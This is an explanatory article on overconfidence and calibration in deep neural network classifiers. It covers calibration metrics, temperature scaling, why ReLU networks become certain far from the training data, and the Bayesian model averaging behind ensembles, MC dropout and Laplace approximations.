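# Overconfidence in deep networks, and how well deep ensembles, MC dropout and Laplace approximations correct it

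## Confidence, calibration and how they are measured

A classifier is overconfident when the probabilities it assigns to its predictions are higher than the fraction of those predictions that are correct. Classifiers sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into species or scans into healthy and diseased. Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which output a probability with each prediction. People use that probability to decide how far to rely on the prediction. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector has low confidence, and a diagnostic network that should pass doubtful cases to a doctor. These safeguards fail if the network assigns a probability of 99% to predictions that are wrong.

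Three common remedies average the predictions of many networks instead of trusting one. MC dropout gets these networks from a single trained network by switching off random units on each pass. The Laplace approximation places a bell-curve distribution around the trained weights and averages over the networks it describes. A deep ensemble consists of several separately trained networks. All three were developed for ordinary predictors, which go straight from input to output. In neuro-symbolic predictors, a network extracts concepts such as "red light" from an image, and fixed logical rules turn the concepts into a label. These predictors can give the right label with a sound probability while being confidently wrong about the concepts behind it. Assessing these failures and remedies requires comparing confidence with the truth, and the available measures do not always agree.

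### From logits to confidence

Take a network that classifies pictures of a traffic light as red, amber or green. For each picture it outputs three raw scores, the logits; say 3, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns logits $z_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The three exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 23.8, so the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The predicted class is red, and its probability, 0.84, is the confidence.

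Because of the exponential, confidence depends strongly on the scale of the logits. Doubling them all, to 6, 2 and 0, raises the confidence in red from 0.84 to 0.98 but leaves the prediction unchanged. A network can therefore become much more confident without classifying any more pictures correctly. The calculation does not ensure that either 0.84 or 0.98 matches how often such pictures show a red light. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, reduces the scale by dividing all logits by one constant, fitted after training.

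Calibration is that tie. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If a classifier is calibrated, 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be right. It is overconfident at that level if only 60 are right, and underconfident if 95 are. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. Any one prediction is either right or wrong, so it can't show that 0.8 was the correct confidence.

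### Expected calibration error

A real network rarely outputs exactly the same confidence twice, so there are no ready-made groups to check. Expected calibration error (ECE) gets around this by sorting $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence, and averaging the gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

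Here are ten invented predictions in bins of width 0.2. The two lowest bins are empty and drop out.

| Bin | Confidence of right predictions | Confidence of wrong predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2/10 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.66, 0.72, 0.78 | none | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 3/10 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.92, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.88, 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 5/10 |

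The ECE is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.34, or about 0.26. The classifier is badly overconfident in the top bin, where a user would trust it most, and underconfident in the middle bin. These errors partly cancel in the overall averages, so an accuracy of 0.70 and a mean confidence of 0.79 suggest only mild overconfidence.

### Log loss and the Brier score

Two other measures need no bins, because they score each prediction separately and then average.

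Lower values are better for both log loss and the Brier score. Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. In the traffic-light example, it is 0.17 if the light was red and 3.17 if it was green. The Brier score is the squared difference between each predicted probability and the truth (1 for the true class, 0 for the others), averaged over the classes. For the same picture, it is 0.01 if the light was red and 0.55 if it was green.

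Both measures reward honest probabilities, and for two classes the proof is short. Suppose an event happens with true chance $q$ and a forecaster reports $p$. The expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when $p = q$. Expected log loss, $-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$, is also lowest at $p = q$. If the true chance is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected log loss of 0.61, while reporting 0.99 gives 1.39. Statisticians call a score whose expected value is lowest at $p = q$ a proper scoring rule.

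ECE is not a proper scoring rule, so a useless model can get a perfect score. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes ten pictures, seven of cats, two of dogs and one of a toad. A model that outputs "cat" with confidence 0.7 for every picture has an ECE of exactly 0, even though it has learned only the base rate.

Log loss and the Brier score distinguish a calibrated but uninformative model from a useful one. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) compares two classifiers on data split evenly between two classes. One always gives the first class a probability of 0.5. The other gives it 0.8 for half the inputs and 0.2 for the rest, and these probabilities match the observed frequencies. Both have an ECE of 0, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.16, and their log losses are 0.69 and 0.50. The second classifier scores better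 because it has higher resolution, which is how far a model's groups of predictions depart from the base rate. The Brier score is exactly equal to miscalibration − resolution + a term for how hard the dataset is, which for the second classifier is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16.

Neither the Brier score nor log loss isolates calibration. A better Brier score may only reflect better accuracy. Lane also points out that log loss is infinite if the true class ever gets probability zero, and that a single confident prediction on a mislabelled example can dominate the average. So it makes sense to report ECE alongside at least one proper score.

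### Where ECE misleads

The choice of bins can change ECE substantially. With two bins of width 0.5, the ten predictions above have an ECE of 0.09 instead of 0.26, because most of the overconfident and underconfident predictions now share a bin and their errors cancel. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that this cancellation can hide miscalibration. With ten bins of width 0.1, the ECE is 0.35, because most of the occupied bins hold a single prediction, whose accuracy is either 0 or 1 and so cannot match a confidence strictly between the two.

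Ten predictions are far too few, and thousands would make the measured ECE more stable but not fully reliable. Lane reports that measured ECE falls as the test set grows even when the model's calibration stays fixed, so results from test sets of different sizes are hard to compare. Most of a confident network's predictions also fall into the last few bins. Using bins with equal numbers of predictions reduces the bias but makes some bins very wide. Researchers usually choose 10 to 20 bins out of habit, but Lane cites an experiment in which cross-validation picked a number in that range, 14 bins for 5,000 predictions. ECE is therefore a usable rough gauge, but a small difference between two methods should not count for much, especially when the binning differs.

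ECE also contains no information about which predictions are wrong, and finer or cleverer binning does not fix this. If the two errors in the top bin of the table moved from the predictions at 0.88 and 0.95 to those at 0.97 and 0.98, the bin's accuracy and mean confidence would stay the same, and so would the ECE, even though the classifier's mistakes would now be where its confidence is highest. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) makes the related point that one wildly wrong prediction may barely change the total. Anyone who wants to use confidence to identify errors therefore needs to check separately how well it does so.

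The standard version of ECE also uses only the top class. Pavlovic gives the example of two models that both output "no creature" with equal confidence for an image of the road, but divide the remaining probability differently between "person" and "animal". ECE scores these outputs the same, although a car should perhaps brake differently in the two cases.

### Three different tests

A calibration figure also depends on the inputs behind it. People often run together three tests that a classifier can pass or fail independently.

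Calibration is easiest on familiar data, meaning test inputs from the same source as the training data. Good results on such data are useful, but they apply only to the conditions under which the developers collected their examples.

Calibration is harder under distribution shift, where the classes stay the same but the inputs change. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) rotated and displaced handwritten digits by growing amounts, and applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to photographs. Every image still has a correct label, so accuracy, ECE and the Brier score can still be computed. Accuracy will fall, and ideally confidence falls with it. Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration on ordinary test data did not guarantee this.

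Artificial distortions may not resemble the changes that a deployed system encounters. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with real-world shifts, including new hospital scanners, different staining of tissue samples and cameras in new locations. Techniques that improved calibration on shifted images often worsened it on unshifted ones, so a developer may have to choose which to optimise. The trade-off was clear on five of the eight datasets.

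The remaining test is how well a classifier detects unfamiliar inputs, which belong to none of its classes, such as letters shown to a digit classifier. No class is correct for these inputs, so ECE, which compares confidence with accuracy, does not apply. The test instead checks whether the classifier is more uncertain on letters than on digits. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect separation.

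AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size, so a method can be good at detecting unusual inputs even when its confidence is badly calibrated. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%, far too high for inputs that contain no digit. The AUROC was still 90%, because the network was usually even more confident on real digits.

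AUROC also depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs are used. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text. The AUROC was 80% with tweets as the unfamiliar input, but 61% with weblogs, whose style is closer to that of newspapers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) concludes more generally that such figures reflect both the quality of an uncertainty measure and the particular kind of shift being tested.

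Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, go further and object to the whole approach, because being uncertain about an input is different from finding it unfamiliar. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) illustrates the difference in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* with a digit classifier trained with MC dropout and then shown pictures of clothing. Some of the digits got high uncertainty, and some of the clothes got low uncertainty. High uncertainty on a digit need not be a failure, since some handwriting is hard to read, but low uncertainty on clothing is.

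### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

An illegible digit is an example of data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, because the input itself is ambiguous. If a scrawl could equally be a 1 or a 7, more training images will not reveal which one the writer meant, and the correct output is a probability of 0.5 for each. According to the definitions in *JUCAL* (2026), even someone who knew the true distribution of labels would face this uncertainty. A different kind of measurement, such as a recording of the pen's movement, might still reduce or resolve it.

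Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is doubt about which of the models that fit the data is right. Suppose every 7 in the training set lacks a crossbar, and the classifier is then given a 7 with one. Two networks that agree on all the training images may disagree here, and there is no reason in the training data to prefer either. Adding crossed sevens to the training set would remove the doubt. A single network leaves out this second kind of uncertainty, and averaging over many networks is meant to include it in the final probability.

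Ordinary calibration measures do not separate uncertainty in the data from uncertainty about the model. If every network in an ensemble gives one input a probability of 0.7, and the networks disagree widely on another input but average 0.7, expected calibration error (ECE) does not distinguish the two inputs because it uses only the average. Hoarau (2026) therefore argues in *Can We Trust Our Models?* that good calibration is no evidence that a method's estimates of model uncertainty are reliable.

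Researchers disagree about whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be measured separately. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, conclude that the two cannot be split exactly, and cite experiments across a wide range of methods in which estimates of one tracked estimates of the other, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The definitions are also unsettled. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that does not come from noise in the data cannot be reduced by any amount of further data of the usual kind, but can be removed by a single observation of another kind.

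## Why trained classifiers are too confident

Overconfidence has two causes. On familiar data, the usual training loss keeps rewarding higher confidence after accuracy has stopped improving. Far from the training data, many common networks become almost certain of some class merely because the input is large. Temperature scaling can largely correct overconfidence on familiar data, but not on inputs far from the training data.

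### Training rewards confidence without limit

Developers usually train classifiers by minimising cross-entropy, which is log loss averaged over the training examples. The standard method is gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

Suppose the traffic-light network already classifies every training picture correctly. The earlier picture of a red light, with logits 3, 1 and 0, has a loss of 0.17. Doubling the logits cuts the loss to 0.021, and tripling them cuts it to 0.0026. Softmax never gives a class a probability of exactly 1, so scaling up the logits always lowers the loss further.

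The same growth does harm on new data, where the network makes mistakes. Suppose a two-class network has the same logit gap $g$ (the predicted class's logit minus the other one) on every input, so its confidence is always $1/(1+e^{-g})$. It classifies all its training examples correctly, but only 90% of the test examples.

| Logit gap | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
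| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.413 | 0.90 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.507 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1.000 | 0.90 |

The test loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, where confidence matches accuracy. Gradient descent uses only the training loss, which falls with every row of the table. By the last row, the test loss is three times its minimum because each mistake has a loss of about 10.

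For linear classifiers, whose logits are weighted sums of the inputs, this growth never ends. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* for two-class training sets that some choice of weights, $w_*$, classifies perfectly. Wherever the weights are, moving them slightly in the direction of $w_*$ raises the correct class's logit relative to the other's on every example, which lowers the loss. The slope of the loss is therefore never zero, so gradient descent never stops changing the weights. Over $t$ steps, the weights grow roughly as $\log t$ and the loss falls as $1/t$. In the long run, taking ten times as many steps adds about 2.3 to the smallest logit gap in the training set.

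During the extra steps, the weights grow and the boundary between the classes slowly approaches the one with the widest margin on either side, so accuracy on new data can keep improving even when the training loss is already tiny and the loss on held-out data is rising. The proof requires plain gradient descent with no penalty on large weights, and it extends to deep networks only in a restricted case.

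Guo and colleagues observed the same split between test error and log loss in a real deep network. They trained a 110-layer ResNet (a network with shortcuts that carry signals past some layers) on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Test error and test log loss both dropped when they reduced the step size after 250 passes through the data. After that, log loss rose while test error fell from 29% to 27%. Keeping the version with the fewest errors therefore gives worse probabilities than keeping the version with the lowest log loss.

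In Guo and colleagues' other experiments, deeper and wider networks had higher ECE, as did a network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered ECE, which kept falling as weight decay increased well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. This fits the account above, since the penalty restrains the logits, but they do not claim to have shown causation.

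### Temperature scaling and the results of 2017

If training mainly inflates the logits, temperature scaling should correct most of the overconfidence. This method divides every logit by a temperature $T$, chosen to minimize log loss on held-out examples. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it, without changing accuracy. In the last row of the table, a temperature of about 4.5 brings the gap of 10 back to 2.2 and the confidence to 0.90.

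Guo and colleagues tried this on networks for images and text. These are some of their results, with ECE computed over 15 bins:

| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.055 | 0.019 |
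| 20 News (news articles, 20 topics) | Deep averaging network | 0.080 | 0.041 |

Guo and colleagues concluded that modern networks, unlike those of a decade earlier, were poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of LeNet, a 1990s design, was close to its accuracy. ResNet was more accurate but far more overconfident.

More flexible corrections did little or no better on images. One gave every class its own multiplier, and the fitted multipliers came out nearly equal. Another let each class's new logit depend on the logits of all the classes, which takes 10,000 multipliers for 100 classes. It overfitted the held-out data and raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.255. The success of a single constant is good evidence that most of the miscalibration came from logits that were too large overall. The evidence from text is weaker, because temperature scaling removed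 only about half of the calibration error on the news articles.

Errors of this size still occur. In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) report ECEs of 0.044 to 0.102 for established methods on CIFAR-10, against 0.010 for their own temperature-scaled model. Surprisingly, the established methods included temperature scaling, which had brought the ECE below 0.01 for every CIFAR-10 network that Guo and colleagues tested. Differences in training and fitting probably explain much of the gap between the two papers' results for temperature scaling.

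### Newer image models

The 2017 results suggested that calibration would keep getting worse as networks grew larger and more accurate. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested this on 180 image models from 16 families and found no such general trend. Several recent families were more accurate and better calibrated than the older networks. Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer were among the best. Neither uses the convolutions (small filters that slide over the image) of earlier designs.

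Within most families, larger models still had somewhat higher ECE. One large Vision Transformer had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, against 19.4% and 0.010 for a smaller one. Longer pretraining also made models more accurate and slightly worse calibrated, as the account of logit growth would predict. The amount of pretraining data had little effect on calibration. When Minderer and colleagues pretrained the same ResNet-based model on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, its ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. They suspect that architecture explains much of the difference between families, but they did not isolate its effect.

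One study tested whether a small loss of calibration matters in practice when a user can decline a doubtful prediction for a fixed penalty. It compared two models, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty, counting both errors and declined predictions, unless the user declined more than about 70% of predictions.

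One family in the study, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was strongly underconfident, and it was the only one trained with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 1. With two classes and a target of 0.9, the loss is lowest at a logit gap of 2.2, so training no longer pushes the gap beyond that point. Minderer and colleagues trained another EfficientNet with different amounts of smoothing. Some smoothing gave the lowest ECE before temperature scaling, but after it the model without smoothing was best at every level of image corruption. They conclude that label smoothing simply lowers confidence overall, as a temperature does, but without fitting the amount to the data.

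By 2025, underconfidence was no longer limited to one model family. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) measured three models it classed as current-generation (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) and three older ones. All three newer models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for a Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced these ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, so most of ConvNeXt's calibration error was again one of scale, but with confidence too low rather than too high.

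Unusually, the newer models became better calibrated under distribution shift. On a second set of ImageNet photographs, which other researchers had collected later by the same procedure, the ECE of the newer models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Hekler and colleagues count this as greater robustness, and recommend ConvNeXt partly for that reason. Minderer and colleagues had already given a less favorable explanation for EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. Shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, so a model that starts out underconfident becomes well calibrated at a particular amount of shift and overconfident beyond it.

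This also helps explain why rescaling can make calibration worse under shift. Correcting an underconfident model raises its confidence, so its underconfidence no longer offsets the overconfidence that shift causes. Temperature scaling fitted on ordinary photographs raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 on heavily corrupted images and by 0.034 on the most corrupted ones, compared with no scaling.

Nobody has established why the newer models are underconfident. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, augmentation (training on altered copies of images) and regularisation (techniques that restrain overfitting) as possible causes, but did not separate their effects. One of their results suggests that training plays a part. When they retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, ECE rose along with the error rate, as it does in older models.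 *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) still found overconfidence in every vision-language model it tested on questions about medical images, and larger models did no better. Training therefore often produces overconfidence on familiar data, but not always, so a developer has to measure whether a given model is overconfident or underconfident.

### Why ReLU networks become certain far from the data

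The other cause is how certain networks extend their predictions beyond the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this cause affects almost every network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The theorem also covers networks with convolutions, shortcuts and the usual kinds of pooling, such as the standard ResNet.

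For any given input, each unit in the network is either on or off. As long as this pattern of on and off units stays the same, every layer only multiplies its inputs by constants, adds them up and adds further constants. The logits are then an affine function of the input,

$$f(x) = Vx + b,$$

where $V$ has one row $v_k$ for each class $k$. There are only finitely many patterns, so the space of inputs divides into finitely many regions with flat sides, each with its own $V$ and $b$.

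As an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $a$, it moves outward along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it, so a ray that leaves a region cannot return. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them for all larger $a$.

In that last region $V$ and $b$ no longer change, and the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $l$ is

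$$a\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (b_k - b_l).$$

This is linear in $a$, so as $a$ increases, the gap between the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ and each other class grows at a constant rate. The probability of the leading class is $1/(1 + \sum e^{-\text{gap}})$, where the sum has one term for each other class. As the gaps grow, these terms vanish and confidence tends to 1.

Suppose that there are two classes, A and B, and that the logit of A exceeds that of B by $0.5a - 1$:

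| Scale $a$ | Logit gap | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.982 |
| 20 | 9 | 0.9999 |

The network gives B a slightly higher probability than A at the original scale, but at twenty times that scale it gives A a probability close to 1, even though there is no further evidence for A.

The theorem's only condition is that no region's $V$ contains two identical rows. If the rows for two classes were identical, the gap between those classes' outputs would stay constant along the ray. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine identical rows in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. The theorem covers "almost any" input, not every input, because in rare directions two classes tie exactly for the highest output.

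The theorem does not apply to some networks. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that layer normalisation, commonly used in transformers, keeps the logits bounded by rescaling the signals separately for each input. Batch normalisation does not guarantee this, because it takes its scale from the training data. Bounded logits can still be too large, since a gap of 9 between them is enough for a confidence of 0.9999.

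Radial basis function networks show that high confidence far from the data is not inevitable. Each of their logits is a weighted sum of bumps $e^{-\gamma \|x - x_i\|^2}$ centred on the training examples $x_i$, where $\gamma$ sets how narrow the bumps are. Far from every example all the bumps are close to zero, so all the logits are too, and each of $K$ classes gets a probability close to $1/K$. Hein and colleagues also calculated how far is far enough. All the probabilities are within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

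$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)},$$

where $A$ measures how much the bump weights differ between classes. With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 10$, a distance of about 2.2 keeps every probability between 0.09 and 0.11.

### What happens with real images

The theorem concerns inputs that move outward along a ray without limit. Real images can't do this because their pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so experiments are needed to determine whether networks are overconfident on unfamiliar images.

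Hein and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles. On the test set, its accuracy was 91% and its average confidence was 0.95. Its average confidence was still 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on blurred random noise. They also altered the noise images to maximise the network's confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3. Average confidence on the altered images rounded to 1.000, although they still looked like noise.

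To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by growing factors until the network was 99.9% confident. The noise always reached this confidence, and the median factor for the CIFAR-10 network was 8.1. For networks trained on other datasets, the median ranged from 1.5 (handwritten digits) to 28.1 (house numbers). Most of the scaled inputs are not valid images, so they also forced the pixel values back into the range from 0 to 1. This limit rules out the unlimited scaling in the theorem, but the CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images.

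*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports contrary evidence from eight datasets with shifts such as added noise, drawings in place of photographs, and reviews from different sources. As the inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions tended to move towards one cautious answer, which for a classifier is the overall frequency of each class. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers because they were a poorer match for the patterns that the trained weights respond to. The constants that each layer adds then dominated the output, and in trained networks these constants gave roughly the class frequencies.

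This does not contradict the theorem, which is about inputs of unlimited size, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly changed the appearance of ordinary-sized inputs. The house-number result also fits the direction of their finding, since 0.80 is lower than 0.95. But a fully cautious network with ten equally common classes would have a confidence of 0.10, so confidence had drifted only a small part of the way. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network, and they do not claim to know when the drift is reliable.

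### Why a temperature cannot repair this

Dividing the logits by $T$ changes the gap in the example to $(0.5a - 1)/T$, which still grows linearly without limit, so confidence in A still tends to 1. Confidence passes 0.99 at a scale of about 11 when $T = 1$ and about 39 when $T = 4$. A larger $T$ moves this point further out, but a $T$ large enough to restrain confidence on very distant inputs would leave the network with almost no confidence on familiar ones.

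Another problem is that developers choose the temperature $T$ to match confidence to accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, and those examples contain no information about distant inputs. Rejecting low-confidence predictions does not help, because the distant inputs get high confidence. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence.

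### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues therefore changed the training. In the simpler of their two methods, half of each training batch consists of noise images, and an extra loss term penalises the network's highest class probability on them, which is lowest when all classes are equally probable. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, this lowered average confidence on noise to 0.10, the ideal value for ten classes, and on images of house numbers from 0.80 to 0.33. But when they searched the neighbourhood of the noise images again, average confidence was back at 0.985.

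The stronger method builds this search into training. For each noise image, an optimiser takes 40 steps to find the nearby variant with the highest confidence, and training then lowers the network's confidence on that variant. Average confidence on this worst-case noise fell from 1.000 to 0.11, and average confidence on house numbers fell to 0.26. The error rate on CIFAR-10 was 8.4%, compared with 8.9% with normal training.

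The network remained overconfident on photographs of other objects after noise training. On CIFAR-100, whose images resemble CIFAR-10's but show different objects, average confidence was 0.76 both before and after the training. On pictures of classrooms, it was 0.74 before and 0.75 after. The network apparently learns to recognise inputs that look like noise, which helps little with a sharp photograph of an unknown object.

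The theorem still holds after this training because the network still uses ReLUs. The median factor by which noise had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for the CIFAR-10 network but stayed at 9.9 for the CIFAR-100 network. The training helped more within the valid pixel range, where the share of scaled noise images with over 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for the CIFAR-10 network. The share for the house-number network fell only to 50.2%. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a different architecture can remove the problem.

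Training on real photographs instead of noise does not remove the overconfidence either. Rashid and colleagues tested Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain on unrelated images, in this case 300,000 of them. When they set the confidence threshold to accept 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the network also accepted all of the random noise they had multiplied by 10,000, as did a network with normal training.

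Their own method, PreLoad, adds an output class for unfamiliar inputs. The logit for this class is a positively weighted sum of the squares of the network's final features, plus a constant. Far from the data, the ordinary logits grow in proportion to $a$, while the new one grows with $a^2$ and must eventually overtake them. For example, if an ordinary logit is $0.5a$ and the new one is $0.01a^2$, the new one is larger once $a$ exceeds 50. In the test with scaled noise, PreLoad wrongly accepted none of the inputs.

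The squared term prevents overconfidence on inputs far from the training data, but it does little for unfamiliar images of ordinary size. On six sets of such images, PreLoad wrongly accepted 6.0% on average when trained on CIFAR-10, against 51.1% for a normal network. A network with an extra class but no squared term accepted 5.7%, so nearly all of this gain came from training on outlier images. When trained on CIFAR-100, PreLoad still accepted 25.9%. The Laplace approximation can also keep confidence on distant inputs below a fixed limit, and it needs no outlier images.

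## What averaging over many models promises

Both causes of overconfidence concern a single network, but many settings of the weights fit the same training data about equally well. The Bayesian argument is that a prediction should average over all these settings, counting each in proportion to its plausibility given the data. Experiments support this argument fairly well on data similar to the training data, but much less well on shifted data.

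### Weighing every setting of the weights

The calculation starts from a prior $p(w)$, a probability distribution over the weights $w$ before any data. The usual choice is a bell curve centred on zero for each weight, which makes small weights more plausible than large ones. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data $D$ to give the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}$$

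The likelihood, $p(D \mid w)$, is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to all the training labels. Its logarithm is minus the total log loss on the training set. If two settings of the weights have the same prior density and one has a total loss lower by 1, its posterior density is 2.7 times as high. Ordinary training with weight decay amounts to searching for one setting with high posterior density, since a penalty on squared weights has the same effect as a bell-curve prior. The trained network uses only that setting.

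Bayesian model averaging keeps them. The probability of label $y$ for a new input $x$ is

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s),$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_S$ are random draws from the posterior. The draws count equally because plausible settings already turn up more often among them. What the formula averages is the networks' predicted probabilities, not their weights.

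### Averaging helps only where models disagree

In the earlier example of the 7 with a crossbar, suppose the only classes are 1 and 7. Three networks drawn from the posterior assign probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.10 to class 7. The average is 0.69, which is far less confident than two of the three networks.

Entropy can be used to measure how much of this uncertainty comes from disagreement. The entropy of a prediction, in nats, is $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. With two classes, it ranges from 0 for a fully certain prediction to 0.69 for an even split. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.62, while the three networks' entropies average 0.15. The difference, 0.47, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network, and it is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities.

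| Probabilities of "7" | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

Researchers usually read the entropy in the second row as data uncertainty and the 0.47 in the first row as model uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call this split a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either, depending on the kind of model and the input features.

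In the last row, averaging changes nothing. If all three networks have learned the same mistake from the same misleading examples, the average is as overconfident as each of them.

Because the logarithm is concave, the log loss of the averaged prediction can never exceed the mean of the members' log losses, and it is lower whenever the members give the true class different probabilities. If the digit is a 1, the three networks' losses are 4.61, 4.61 and 0.11, with a mean of 3.11, but the averaged prediction's loss is 1.18. If it is a 7, the mean is 0.77 and the averaged prediction's loss is 0.37. The averaged prediction can still do worse than the best member, whose loss is 0.01 when the digit is a 7.

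Disagreement can also limit confidence far from the training data. Each ReLU network's confidence still tends to 1 there, but if 60% of the networks predict one class and 40% another, the averaged confidence tends to 0.6.

### What an approximation has to choose

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a realistic network, because the integral in the denominator of Bayes' rule covers every possible setting of the weights. Trying just ten values for each of 100 weights would take $10^{100}$ evaluations, and modern networks have millions of weights. Nobody can compute the integral for the prediction exactly either, so every practical method replaces the posterior with something simpler.

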